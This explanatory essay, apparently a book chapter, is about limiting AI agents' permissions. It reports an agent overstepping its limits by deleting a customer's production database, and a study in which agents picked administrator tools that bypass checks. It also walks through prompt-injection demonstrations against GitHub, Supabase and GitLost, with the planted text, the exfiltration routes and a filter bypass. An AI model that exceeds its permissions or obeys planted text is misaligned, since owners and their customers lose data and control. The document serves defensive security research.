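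In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* (August 2026), a Railway customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. Another user replied that Railway had none and suggested telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS already had written rules of that kind, and they had not stopped its agent. Railway does offer viewer access through OAuth, but customers cannot create a viewer token from the ordinary token page.

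Others want roles that vary by environment, so that developers could, for example, change settings in testing but only read logs in production. Railway's *Environment RBAC* describes a partial solution that lets enterprise customers restrict an environment to administrators. That restriction would not have stopped a token made by an administrator.

Railway encourages agents to use its MCP server instead of the API. When an agent connects through OAuth, the user chooses which workspaces and projects it can reach, and the tokens expire quickly. But the default setup reuses the developer's login from Railway's command-line program, so the user never makes that choice. Railway labels destructive tools so that applications can ask for confirmation, but applications can ignore the labels, so they don't limit what the agent is permitted to do. The server also doesn't accept project tokens, the narrowest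 kind that a developer can create by hand, because each action must be traceable to a user.

### A 48-hour delay for every customer

Railway's main repair was to delay deletions made through its API rather than to change its tokens. Customers who deleted a volume through the website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288*, from May 1, announced that the API now waits 48 hours too. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups.

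With this delay in place, PocketOS could have canceled the deletion even if the agent had sent the same request with the same account token. Crane asked Railway's chief executive for help within ten minutes. The service would still have gone down, but probably for minutes or hours instead of a weekend.

The delay also protects against mistakes that least privilege cannot prevent. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer, antjanlaban, found that a database had two volumes attached in the same place. To fix the conflict, the customer deleted one through the API, but it was the one with the production data. The task required deleting a volume, so any token with enough permission for the task would also have allowed the mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

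Narrowing a token lowers one customer's D_client, the damage when a client fails. The delay lowers it for all of Railway's customers, including those who have never checked their tokens. It works the same way whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request, and regardless of why.

Crane had also asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message, which would prevent a deletion rather than reverse it. An ordinary on-screen prompt would not be enough. Railway's command-line program asks for confirmation before it deletes a project, but anyone can skip the prompt by adding "--yes" to the command. The program also checks a two-factor code if the account requires one, and an agent could not supply that code without access to the user's codes.

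### Where the delay does not help

Someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. After that, Railway permanently removes a deleted project and its volumes and keeps no snapshots, according to a Railway employee in *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*. The deletion can also be hard to notice. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer who deleted volumes through the API in August saw a message that the deletion had succeeded, with no mention of the delay. The volumes were not attached to any service, so the website did not show them or offer a way to cancel.

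It is less clear whether the delay covers whole projects. *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) describes a project lost through the command-line program in June 2026. Railway's support staff replied that deletions made through that program or the API were immediate and permanent. This contradicts the changelog, at least for volumes, and fits poorly with the program's code, which in version 5.7.0 asks Railway to schedule a project's deletion. The reply may have been mistaken, or the program may have changed.

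The delay also doesn't help when a client deletes data inside a database but leaves the volume in place. One customer lost data this way and asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two cases "very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards apply to deleting the volume. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends point-in-time recovery for such mistakes. Customers who turn it on beforehand can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, using a continuous record of changes. The same guide warns that only copies stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project.

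No delay or backup can undo the copying of data. If the agent had posted the rental companies' customer records on a public website, PocketOS would still have had the records, but so would anyone who had downloaded them. Likewise, a backup could not have undone the theft of Cloudflare's support cases, which thieves exported from its Salesforce account in three minutes. Delays and backups protect data against loss and unwanted changes, but keeping it private requires limits on what a client can read or where it can send what it reads. A token restricted to domains would have helped keep PocketOS's data private too.

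### As finely as the service allows

Crane could have stored the token more carefully or given the job to an account with a lesser role, but Railway did not offer a token limited to domains. IFTTT's users had the same problem. A customer can work around it by running its own program that holds the broad token and forwards only approved requests, much like the proxy that Fernandes and colleagues suggested.

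Hosting companies can offer finer limits. DigitalOcean, another cloud provider, used to offer only two kinds of personal token, one that could read all of a team's resources and one that could also change them. In April 2024, it introduced tokens limited to particular operations, such as creating a server or updating a firewall (DigitalOcean, 2024). A similar system at Railway would have let Crane limit the token to its purpose, but he would still have had to choose the narrow option. Few people chose it with Fly.io's macaroons, and few switched to AWS's safer metadata service while it was optional.

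A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), suggests that companies often postpone this choice for AI agents. Seventy percent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62 percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter had seen an agent access data it should not have, and a similar share had seen one start an unapproved action.

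Most of those surveyed agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only a quarter named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says this is because it is hard to know what a new agent will need. He says companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

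These answers reflect what managers believe about their own companies, and only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action their agents take. They also do not show how many agents hold permissions they never use. Measuring that would require comparing each agent's permissions with the calls it makes, much as Felt and colleagues did for Android applications.

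## GitHub and Supabase, 2025: agents misled by text they read

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data misused a token on its own. In 2025, two AI security companies showed that a stranger can get an agent to misuse its permissions by leaving text where the agent will read it. Invariant Labs did this with an agent connected to GitHub, and General Analysis with one connected to the database service Supabase. Both demonstrations used accounts and data the researchers had set up, rather than attacking real users. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

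### A planted issue on GitHub

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration GitHub account with several private repositories and one public one, which held a simple Pac-Man game. The owner connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub's official MCP server.

The researchers opened an issue on the game's repository, as any GitHub user could. In the issue, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they praised the project and complained that its author was not widely recognized. To fix this, they asked the reader to go through the README file, or introduction, of each of the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.

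The owner then asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and wrote up what it found in a pull request on the public repository. The pull request included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plans to move to South America.

GitHub received requests to list issues, read private files and open a pull request, all with the owner's valid token. Nothing in the requests showed that a stranger had prompted some of them. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server.

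### A support ticket on Supabase

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes General Analysis's demonstration, in which a company kept its customers' support messages in a Supabase database. According to Tansive, an open-source project for running agents, the database also had a table of secret keys called integration_tokens. In a support message, an attacker told the agent in Cursor, the code editor PocketOS also used, to copy that table into the ticket's thread. When a developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets, it read the message and posted the keys in a reply the attacker could see.

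The attacker could not have read the keys directly, because the database used *row-level security*. An ordinary database permission covers a whole table. Row-level security adds a condition that the database checks for each row. For support messages, the condition might be:

`customer_id = ID of the logged-in customer`

If customer 17 asks for every message, the database returns only customer 17's. A table of secret keys can have a condition that no customer meets, so it appears empty to all of them. The database makes these checks itself, so they still work even if the website's programmer forgets to filter the results.

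But the agent connected with a key for the "service_role", meant for trusted administrative programs. According to SailPoint's *Supabase Service Role JWT*, this key gives full access to every table and bypasses row-level security. Supabase replied to General Analysis that these checks "remain fully enforced" under MCP, but acknowledged that the server had a higher privilege in this case. The database made every check that applied to the agent's role, which did not include row-level security.

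As in the GitHub case, every call was authorized. The database received a query and a new message from an administrator, with no indication that a customer had asked for both.

### Four remedies tested on both cases

The table compares four ways to limit the agents, each used alone.

| Remedy | GitHub case | Supabase case | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to one repository or project | Stops the leak | No effect | Tasks that span repositories or projects |
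| Read-only access | Stops the pull request | Stops the reply | Fixing code, answering tickets |
| Only the permissions of whoever wrote the text | Stops the leak | Stops the leak | Listing all customers' tickets, working on private code |
| Human approval of each call | Stops the leak if the person notices | Stops the leak if the person notices | Unattended work |

If the token had covered only the game's repository, GitHub would have refused the requests for private files. In the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, losvedir pointed out that GitHub's fine-grained tokens could already be limited this way. Invariant Labs also recommends least privilege, but argues that fixed tokens can be too rigid for agents, whose tasks vary.

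Its alternative, which uses its own product, is a rule that limits each session to one repository by blocking any call that names a different repository from earlier calls. This works against the planted issue because the agent has to open the game's repository to read it, and the rule then blocks calls to the private ones. The published example checks only calls that name a repository, so a search across all repositories would need another rule.

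Supabase has a similar setting that limits an agent to one project, but it would not have helped because the tickets and the secret keys were in the same project. A database role that could read only the ticket tables would have protected the keys but not other customers' messages, which the agent needed to list the latest tickets. When a developer replayed the attack on Tansive, rules enforced outside the model blocked it.

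Read-only access would have stopped each agent from publishing the data where it did, but the agent could still have read the data, and another tool could still have sent it out. The protection also depends on what enforces the limit. Supabase's read-only mode runs queries as a database user that cannot write, so the database refuses any changes. Datadog Security Labs found that Anthropic's sample MCP server for the same type of database, which was supposed to be read-only, would run any command.

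Limiting an agent to the permissions of whoever wrote the text protects the most data, but neither agent could have done its whole job that way, and neither could the triage agent. In the Supabase case, an agent restricted to one customer's rows could safely answer that customer's ticket, but it could not list everyone's tickets and would need a separate session for each customer. In the GitHub case, the agent had only its owner's permissions. Limiting it to the stranger's permissions would have prevented it from working on the owner's private code.

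Human approval depends on people paying attention. Claude Desktop asks before each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Supabase also recommends approval, but warns that users will tire of it and that part of a request may be off the screen. A reviewer who read the full pull request would probably have noticed the salary, but a request to read a README file looks ordinary.

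Later evidence suggests asking users to approve commands is a weak safeguard. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a 2026 Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, which decides without asking the user, would have blocked 89 percent of these commands.

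### Permissions that are dangerous together

Each of the GitHub agent's permissions is easy to justify on its own. The agent had to read public issues to help with bug reports, read private repositories to work on private code, and open pull requests to propose changes. A review that compared each permission with the agent's work might have found nothing to remove. The leak needed all three, because the agent read the stranger's text in a public issue, took data from private repositories, and exposed it in a pull request.

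Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, defines its three parts as:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data.

An agent's owner can create this combination without noticing. Suppose one MCP server lets an agent read email, which includes private messages and messages from strangers. A second server fetches web pages, so it can send data out in a web address. Neither server has to be faulty, and each might be fairly safe on its own. Willison argues that companies can usually block the ways data could leave their own products, but cannot protect users who combine tools from several sources.

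Willison says external communication is usually the easiest part to remove because most agents are still useful without it. In June 2026, OpenAI released an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing web requests. Willison approved of it because it uses fixed rules, which an attacker cannot bypass through persuasion as they might with a model.

Such rules can still leave gaps. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so a malicious page could not get Claude to send out private data by adding it to a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's log recorded the name, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic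 closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links on pages it had opened.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
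- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as deleting a file, so the rule covers damage as well as theft. The rule requires supervision, such as human approval, for an agent that needs all three properties.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. Its designers could remove A by showing it only mail from trusted senders, B by giving it no access to real data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

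mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) objects that an inbox holds both spam and private mail, and asks how anyone is supposed to separate them. Meta suggests filtering by sender, but a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message. Support tickets are even harder to separate, because the same message may be both a customer's private data and an attacker's instructions. An agent that reads every customer's tickets therefore has A and B, so only C can be restricted.

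Willison objected that an agent with only A and C, a pair the rule allows, can still do harm. Even without access to private data, it could follow a stranger's instructions to damage something. One could reply that anything worth protecting from damage counts as a sensitive system, so such an agent also has B. But then most agents that do useful work on strangers' messages would have all three properties and need supervision.

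The rule also allows an agent to have both B and C, which were all the PocketOS agent needed to delete the production database. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. Meta also expects that some useful agents will not fit the rule, such as background agents, for which asking for approval is disruptive.

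Whether the rule is still necessary depends on how well agents now resist prompt injection. In July 2026, a company hired by Anthropic tested Anthropic's coding agent against 72 attack scenarios. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4 percent of possible attacks could still work, at the 95 percent confidence level, and real attackers choose the ones that work best.

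Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested an attack that might still succeed. A software package could tell the agent to fetch some files with a second program before running its tests. If that program were malicious, it could steal the data itself. He still prefers to keep dangerous data and tools away from agents.

### What GitHub and Supabase changed

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its hosted MCP server and blocking passwords and keys by default (GitHub, 2025). It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would therefore not have blocked the salary and travel plans in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

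In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues. The filter is on by default, but it would not have removed the planted issue's text, which was in plain, visible English. Users can also load only the tools they need, so an owner could leave out the one for opening pull requests. In January 2026, the server also began hiding tools that the user's token does not permit, according to GitHub (2026). This saves space in the model's input but does not reduce what a broad token permits.

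The December update also introduced an optional *lockdown mode*, which hides from the agent any text in public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. It would have hidden the planted issue, but also strangers' genuine bug reports. GitHub lists sorting new issues as a reason to turn it off, so the triage agent in the earlier example could not use it.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports that a developer who was not a member of a project could not read its issues in lockdown mode, apparently even those from trusted members. The mode has also had a security flaw, described in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*. A server shared by several users could apply the first user's view of a repository to everyone, and so pass a stranger's text to the model.

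Supabase had tried to make its agents harder to deceive by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any instructions in the results, and by experimenting with models that look for dangerous text. These measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Supabase now advises customers never to connect agents directly to production data. Following this advice would have kept the real keys away from the agent, but it would have prevented the agent from reading real tickets.

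Supabase also lets customers turn groups of tools on or off. Read-only mode is optional, although Supabase recommends it as the default. In September 2025, the company was planning tokens limited to particular tools and data, and an MCP server that uses customers' existing row-level rules. An agent on such a server could have a support worker's access instead of an administrator's.

### GitLost: the same pattern in 2026

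In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security published a similar demonstration against GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the system described earlier that gives agents a read-only connection and has a separate job make their changes. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a workflow that responded to new issues in a public repository. The workflow started when someone was assigned to an issue, and its agent could also read the researchers' private repositories.

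The researchers opened an issue signed by an invented vice president of sales. MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026) reproduces the issue's three requests: to change the color of a login page, to give the contents of the public repository's README, and to give the contents of the README in a private repository called testlocal. The agent answered all three in a public comment. The private file contained only a few words of test text, but the same method could have exposed real code.

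The read-only limit worked, because the agent could not have changed anything in testlocal. However, the workflow also let it post one comment, and the rules for that comment did not restrict its content. GitHub's system also tries to detect suspicious output, but Levi reports that the leak got past its safeguards when the private request began with the word "Additionally".

Several developers blamed the researchers, not GitHub. The workflow's own permissions covered only the public repository, so the researchers had to supply a broader token. GitHub's documentation already advised limiting access to the repositories a workflow needs. MCP Directory counters that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and suspects that some organizations have similar tokens, though it has no count of them. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that there was no code fix.

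The developers were right about the remedy. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, the agent could still have answered the first two requests, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private file.

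## Experiments that limit an agent's tools to the task

The owners of the GitLost agent could have limited its token's permissions in advance because it had one fixed job. A general-purpose agent's tasks vary, so researchers have built systems that give it different permissions for each task.

### Permissions for tasks that nobody planned

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent should be able to open the issue on GitLab, a code-hosting service, and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account.

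If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose its permission to write, and it will read text that a stranger may have planted. Clearing the agent's memory and choosing permissions from the new request alone is safe, but it discards everything the agent has learned. If the agent keeps its memory, the planted text may influence the choice of permissions for the next task.

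### Progent: rules for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between an agent and its tools. Each tool call has a name, such as send_email, and arguments, such as the recipient and the text. The checker compares both with a list of rules. One rule might let the agent read the 20 most recent emails, and another might let it send Slack messages only to a user called alice. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and the checker blocks any call that no rule covers. After a blocked call, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

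In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. A language model writes the first rules from this request alone, and they allow only a search for that email. The instructions in the email are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model then proposes letting the agent read recent emails, look up the Slack account and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found that the user's Slack name is alice, the model narrows the last rule to messages sent to alice.

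One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. The agent follows it and calls send_email, but no rule allows the call, so the checker blocks it. The agent then posts the summary as the user wanted.

The model that writes the rules also sees the planted instruction, and might respond by proposing a rule that allows send_email. Progent therefore checks every proposed change with a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. The solver tests whether:

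`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Adding the Slack tools or send_email is an expansion, but limiting Slack messages to alice is not.

The solver can detect an expansion but cannot determine whether it is legitimate. In the example, the good and bad expansions both come from text in the user's inbox. Refusing every expansion would stop the attack but also the task, because the first rules allow only a search. Whoever approves expansions has to know that the agent is allowed to follow instructions in the to-do list but not in the other emails.

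### How well Progent worked

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. AgentDojo gives the agent a user's task, hides an attacker's task in the data the agent will read, and measures how often the agent completes each. The researchers also used ASB, a benchmark that covers ten kinds of agent.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
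|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results without Progent are now mostly of historical interest. The two models that resisted planted instructions better followed fewer of them even without Progent, and Progent stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The agents completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues do not report how much the extra model calls added to running time or cost.

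The solver contributed little to these results. Progent approved every expansion of permissions automatically in these tests, to simulate a careless user, so nothing prevented the policy model from adding a dangerous permission. The low attack rates therefore show how well that model wrote the rules and resisted the planted text. When it wrote the rules once, from the user's request, and never changed them, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything untrusted.

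When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. But the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would always refuse to add an attacker's address, unlike most of the testers in Anthropic's approval study. Progent does give reviewers less to read, since only 6 percent of the policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions. This was partly because the researchers had allowed harmless read-only tools from the start.

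Shi and colleagues also tried attacks designed to defeat Progent. Some used planted text that instructed the policy model to allow every tool, and others reminded it to permit the tools the attack needed. They also used a program called AgentVigil to search automatically for wording that worked. These attacks succeeded only slightly more often than the ordinary ones, even when every expansion of permissions was approved. These tests give stronger evidence than tests with a fixed set of attacks, although a more persistent attacker might do better.

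Some attacks need no permissions beyond those the task requires. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a particular hotel, because an agent allowed to book hotels can book that one. In the to-do example, planted text could make the agent post a false summary to alice, since the Slack rule restricts only the recipient.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

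Progent depends on a language model to write good rules. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates an agent's permissions from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. It sits between the agent and the services and keeps the user's real credentials, so the agent never holds them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer the latest email about next week's event and say that they are free on Friday. The agent submits a plan to list the messages and read one. MiniScope determines that this needs only read access to Gmail and asks the user to grant it. The email is an invitation to a film night, but it also tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The deceived agent submits a new plan to send the reply and delete the message, and MiniScope asks the user for full access, including deletion. The user never asked to delete anything and can refuse, but refusing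 also blocks the reply because the prompt covers both sending and deleting.

MiniScope has to calculate which scopes to request because several scopes can allow the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope gives each scope a cost equal to the number of operations it allows, then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan. If x(v) is 1 when it selects scope v and 0 when it does not, it minimizes:

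`sum over all scopes v of cost(v) × x(v)`

For each call in the plan, the selected scopes must include at least one that allows it. Picking the lowest-weight scope for each call separately can give a higher total weight than necessary. In an invented example, scope A allows the first call and has a weight of 3, scope B allows the second and has a weight of 4, and scope C allows both and has a weight of 5. Picking separately gives A and B, with a total weight of 7, compared with 5 for C alone.

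Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, because a scope with three ways to delete mail counts as safer than one with ten ways to read it. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another measure. But *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that a task may have no single smallest set of permissions, and points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether its answer is unique. For example, an agent might do a job either by reading every calendar or by editing just one. Which is "least" depends on whether the owner worries more about privacy or damage.

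Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that language models had written for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared its choices with those of models told to select the minimum scopes for the same plans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's choices for 70 to 83 percent of requests, and two open-weight models did so for 20 to 34 percent. On requests that involved several services, GPT-5's selections allowed 12 percent more operations than necessary on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed more than twice as many.

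MiniScope increased the average time for requests that involved several services only slightly, from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. Having GPT-5 select the scopes instead increased the average to 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more per request.

The same method revealed unnecessary permissions in products that people were using. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, although its features needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, but the connector let users only read them. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

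The MiniScope paper did not measure how often attacks succeed against the system. MiniScope's protection against a deceived agent depends largely on the user, because it finds the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan needs, and that plan may already include the attacker's steps. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few. After that, MiniScope would carry out the deletion in the film-night example without confirmation.

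MiniScope also cannot limit an agent more finely than the service's scopes do. For example, an agent with permission to send Slack messages can usually send them to anyone in the company. Progent can restrict the agent to messaging only alice.

### CaMeL: labels that follow the data

An attacker may be able to succeed without making the agent use a different tool, for example by changing the recipient of an email that the user wanted to send. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing little progress toward a robust solution in two and a half years.

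Suppose a user types, "Send the March invoice to the accountant whose address is in Tuesday's meeting notes." *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the system would handle such a request. A privileged model sees the request but not the notes, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, it might be:

`notes = find_file("Tuesday meeting notes")`

`address = extract("accountant's email address", notes)`

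`invoice = find_file("March invoice")`

`send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)`

A second, quarantined model does the extraction. It reads the notes but cannot call tools or give the first model instructions. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, runs the steps and calls the tools. If the notes contain an instruction to delete files, the interpreter does not follow it, because none of the steps deletes anything.

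An attacker who can edit the notes could still replace the accountant's address, and the program would send the invoice to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL attaches a label to every value, recording its sources and who may read it. (CaMeL's term for these labels is "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's tickets, they are records kept by the interpreter.) Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments. For send_email, the policy might require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. If the invoice's label lists only the user and the accountant as readers, the interpreter will refuse to send it to the attacker.

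This works only if the label accurately states who may read the invoice. If the label names only the user, the policy also blocks the agent from sending the invoice to the real accountant. If the label lets anyone read it, the policy allows the agent to send it to the attacker's address. Somebody also has to write a sensible policy for each tool.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Shi and colleagues, however, write that CaMeL affects task completion and requires changes to the agent's internal design. Some loss seems unavoidable on tasks like the to-do list, because CaMeL's planning model could not plan the steps without seeing the email containing the instructions.

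*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines what a company would need in order to use CaMeL. It criticizes CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as exceptions, which redirect a program when an error occurs, make it hard to prove in advance where data can go. It also explains what CaMeL adds to a sandbox that restricts network connections. If the sandbox permits email, a deceived agent can put secrets in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from.

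### Approving exact values and hiding dangerous tools

A scope can let an agent make bank transfers, but it cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can include such values, but according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), each call still needs its own authorization, so the user has to confirm every step. The paper's alternative, PAuth, authorizes a whole task at once and limits the agent to the operations and values that the task implies. On AgentDojo and in a separate test with an agent called OpenClaw, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. These results on a fixed set of tasks do not establish how PAuth would handle a vaguer request. If a user asks an agent to pay Bob what the user owes him, the amount may have to come from a message that someone else can write.

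In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose hiding risky tools until the agent needs them and has authorization. An agent that is only summarizing an email would not see send_email. The tool appears when the task requires it and a trusted source has recorded a necessary fact, such as the user's confirmation of the recipient. Text in an email cannot count as that confirmation. The software that runs the tools must also reject calls to hidden ones, or a deceived agent could still call them by name.

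The system also prefers less dangerous ways to reach the same goal. It gives each plan one point per step, plus a penalty for each risky action, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. The penalty is multiplied by a setting that reflects how cautious the owner is. Deletion has a penalty of 4. At the default setting of 2, a one-step plan that deletes something scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while a plan with three harmless steps scores 3, so the system chooses the longer plan.

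Iyer and Babu tested this defense on their own benchmark with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Planted instructions never got an agent to call a hidden high-risk tool, and the agents still completed tasks that required authorization. The defense failed when the researchers let planted text forge the confirmation. It also does not prevent an agent from misusing a tool once the tool has appeared, so it would need something like Progent's rules to control the tool's arguments.

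### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

These systems are designed as if an agent will use whatever permissions it has. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents limit themselves. They wrote 544 scenarios in which an agent could choose among six tools, each able to complete the task alone. Three were ordinary tools, and the other three did more than necessary, for example by using an administrator's powers, skipping a safety check or making a temporary change permanent. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

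Each ordinary tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it and worked the second time. The powerful tools always worked. The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool within five turns, while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used an unnecessarily powerful tool |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
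| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |

Agents often chose a powerful tool after an ordinary one had failed. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios. It did so in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. In one scenario, the user asked Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, to enroll a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrollment tool returned an error with the message that the service was momentarily unavailable and an instruction to try again. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that bypassed all the enrollment checks. The PocketOS agent's deletion also followed a credential mismatch.

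In the test, an agent that tried a different ordinary tool after each error, instead of retrying the same one, got errors from all three. Few real services are that unreliable, so the rates may be higher than in normal use. The tools were also simulated, so the agents faced no real consequences.

Ordinary safety training, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, did not reliably stop them from using unnecessarily powerful tools for harmless ones. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training with one such method, AgentAlign. Ministral-8B's score for harmful behavior fell from 67.4 to 10.5 percent, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent. Qwen2.5-7B also became less harmful, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

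The researchers then compared a written instruction with training in tool choice. The instruction told agents to prefer minimal privileges and to retry at the same level before using a more powerful tool. It reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools, but its effect weakened once the ordinary tools started to fail. For the training, the researchers first showed models 1,994 examples of good tool choices, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives a score. A model received 1 point for finishing the task with ordinary tools and −1 for using a powerful one too early.

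Training worked better than the instruction. It reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B reached 18.9 percent. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell only slightly. But the training used the same pattern of errors as the test, so the models may have partly learned that a second attempt always works. They might do worse during a long outage.

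Withholding the powerful tools would have reduced every model's rate of using them to zero, and all 544 tasks would still have been possible. Real tasks are harder to restrict this way because nobody knows beforehand whether the ordinary tools will be enough. Still, even the trained models chose powerful tools unnecessarily often enough that a model's preference for weaker tools cannot replace limits on its permissions.

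### Who writes the policy, and what it wrongly blocks

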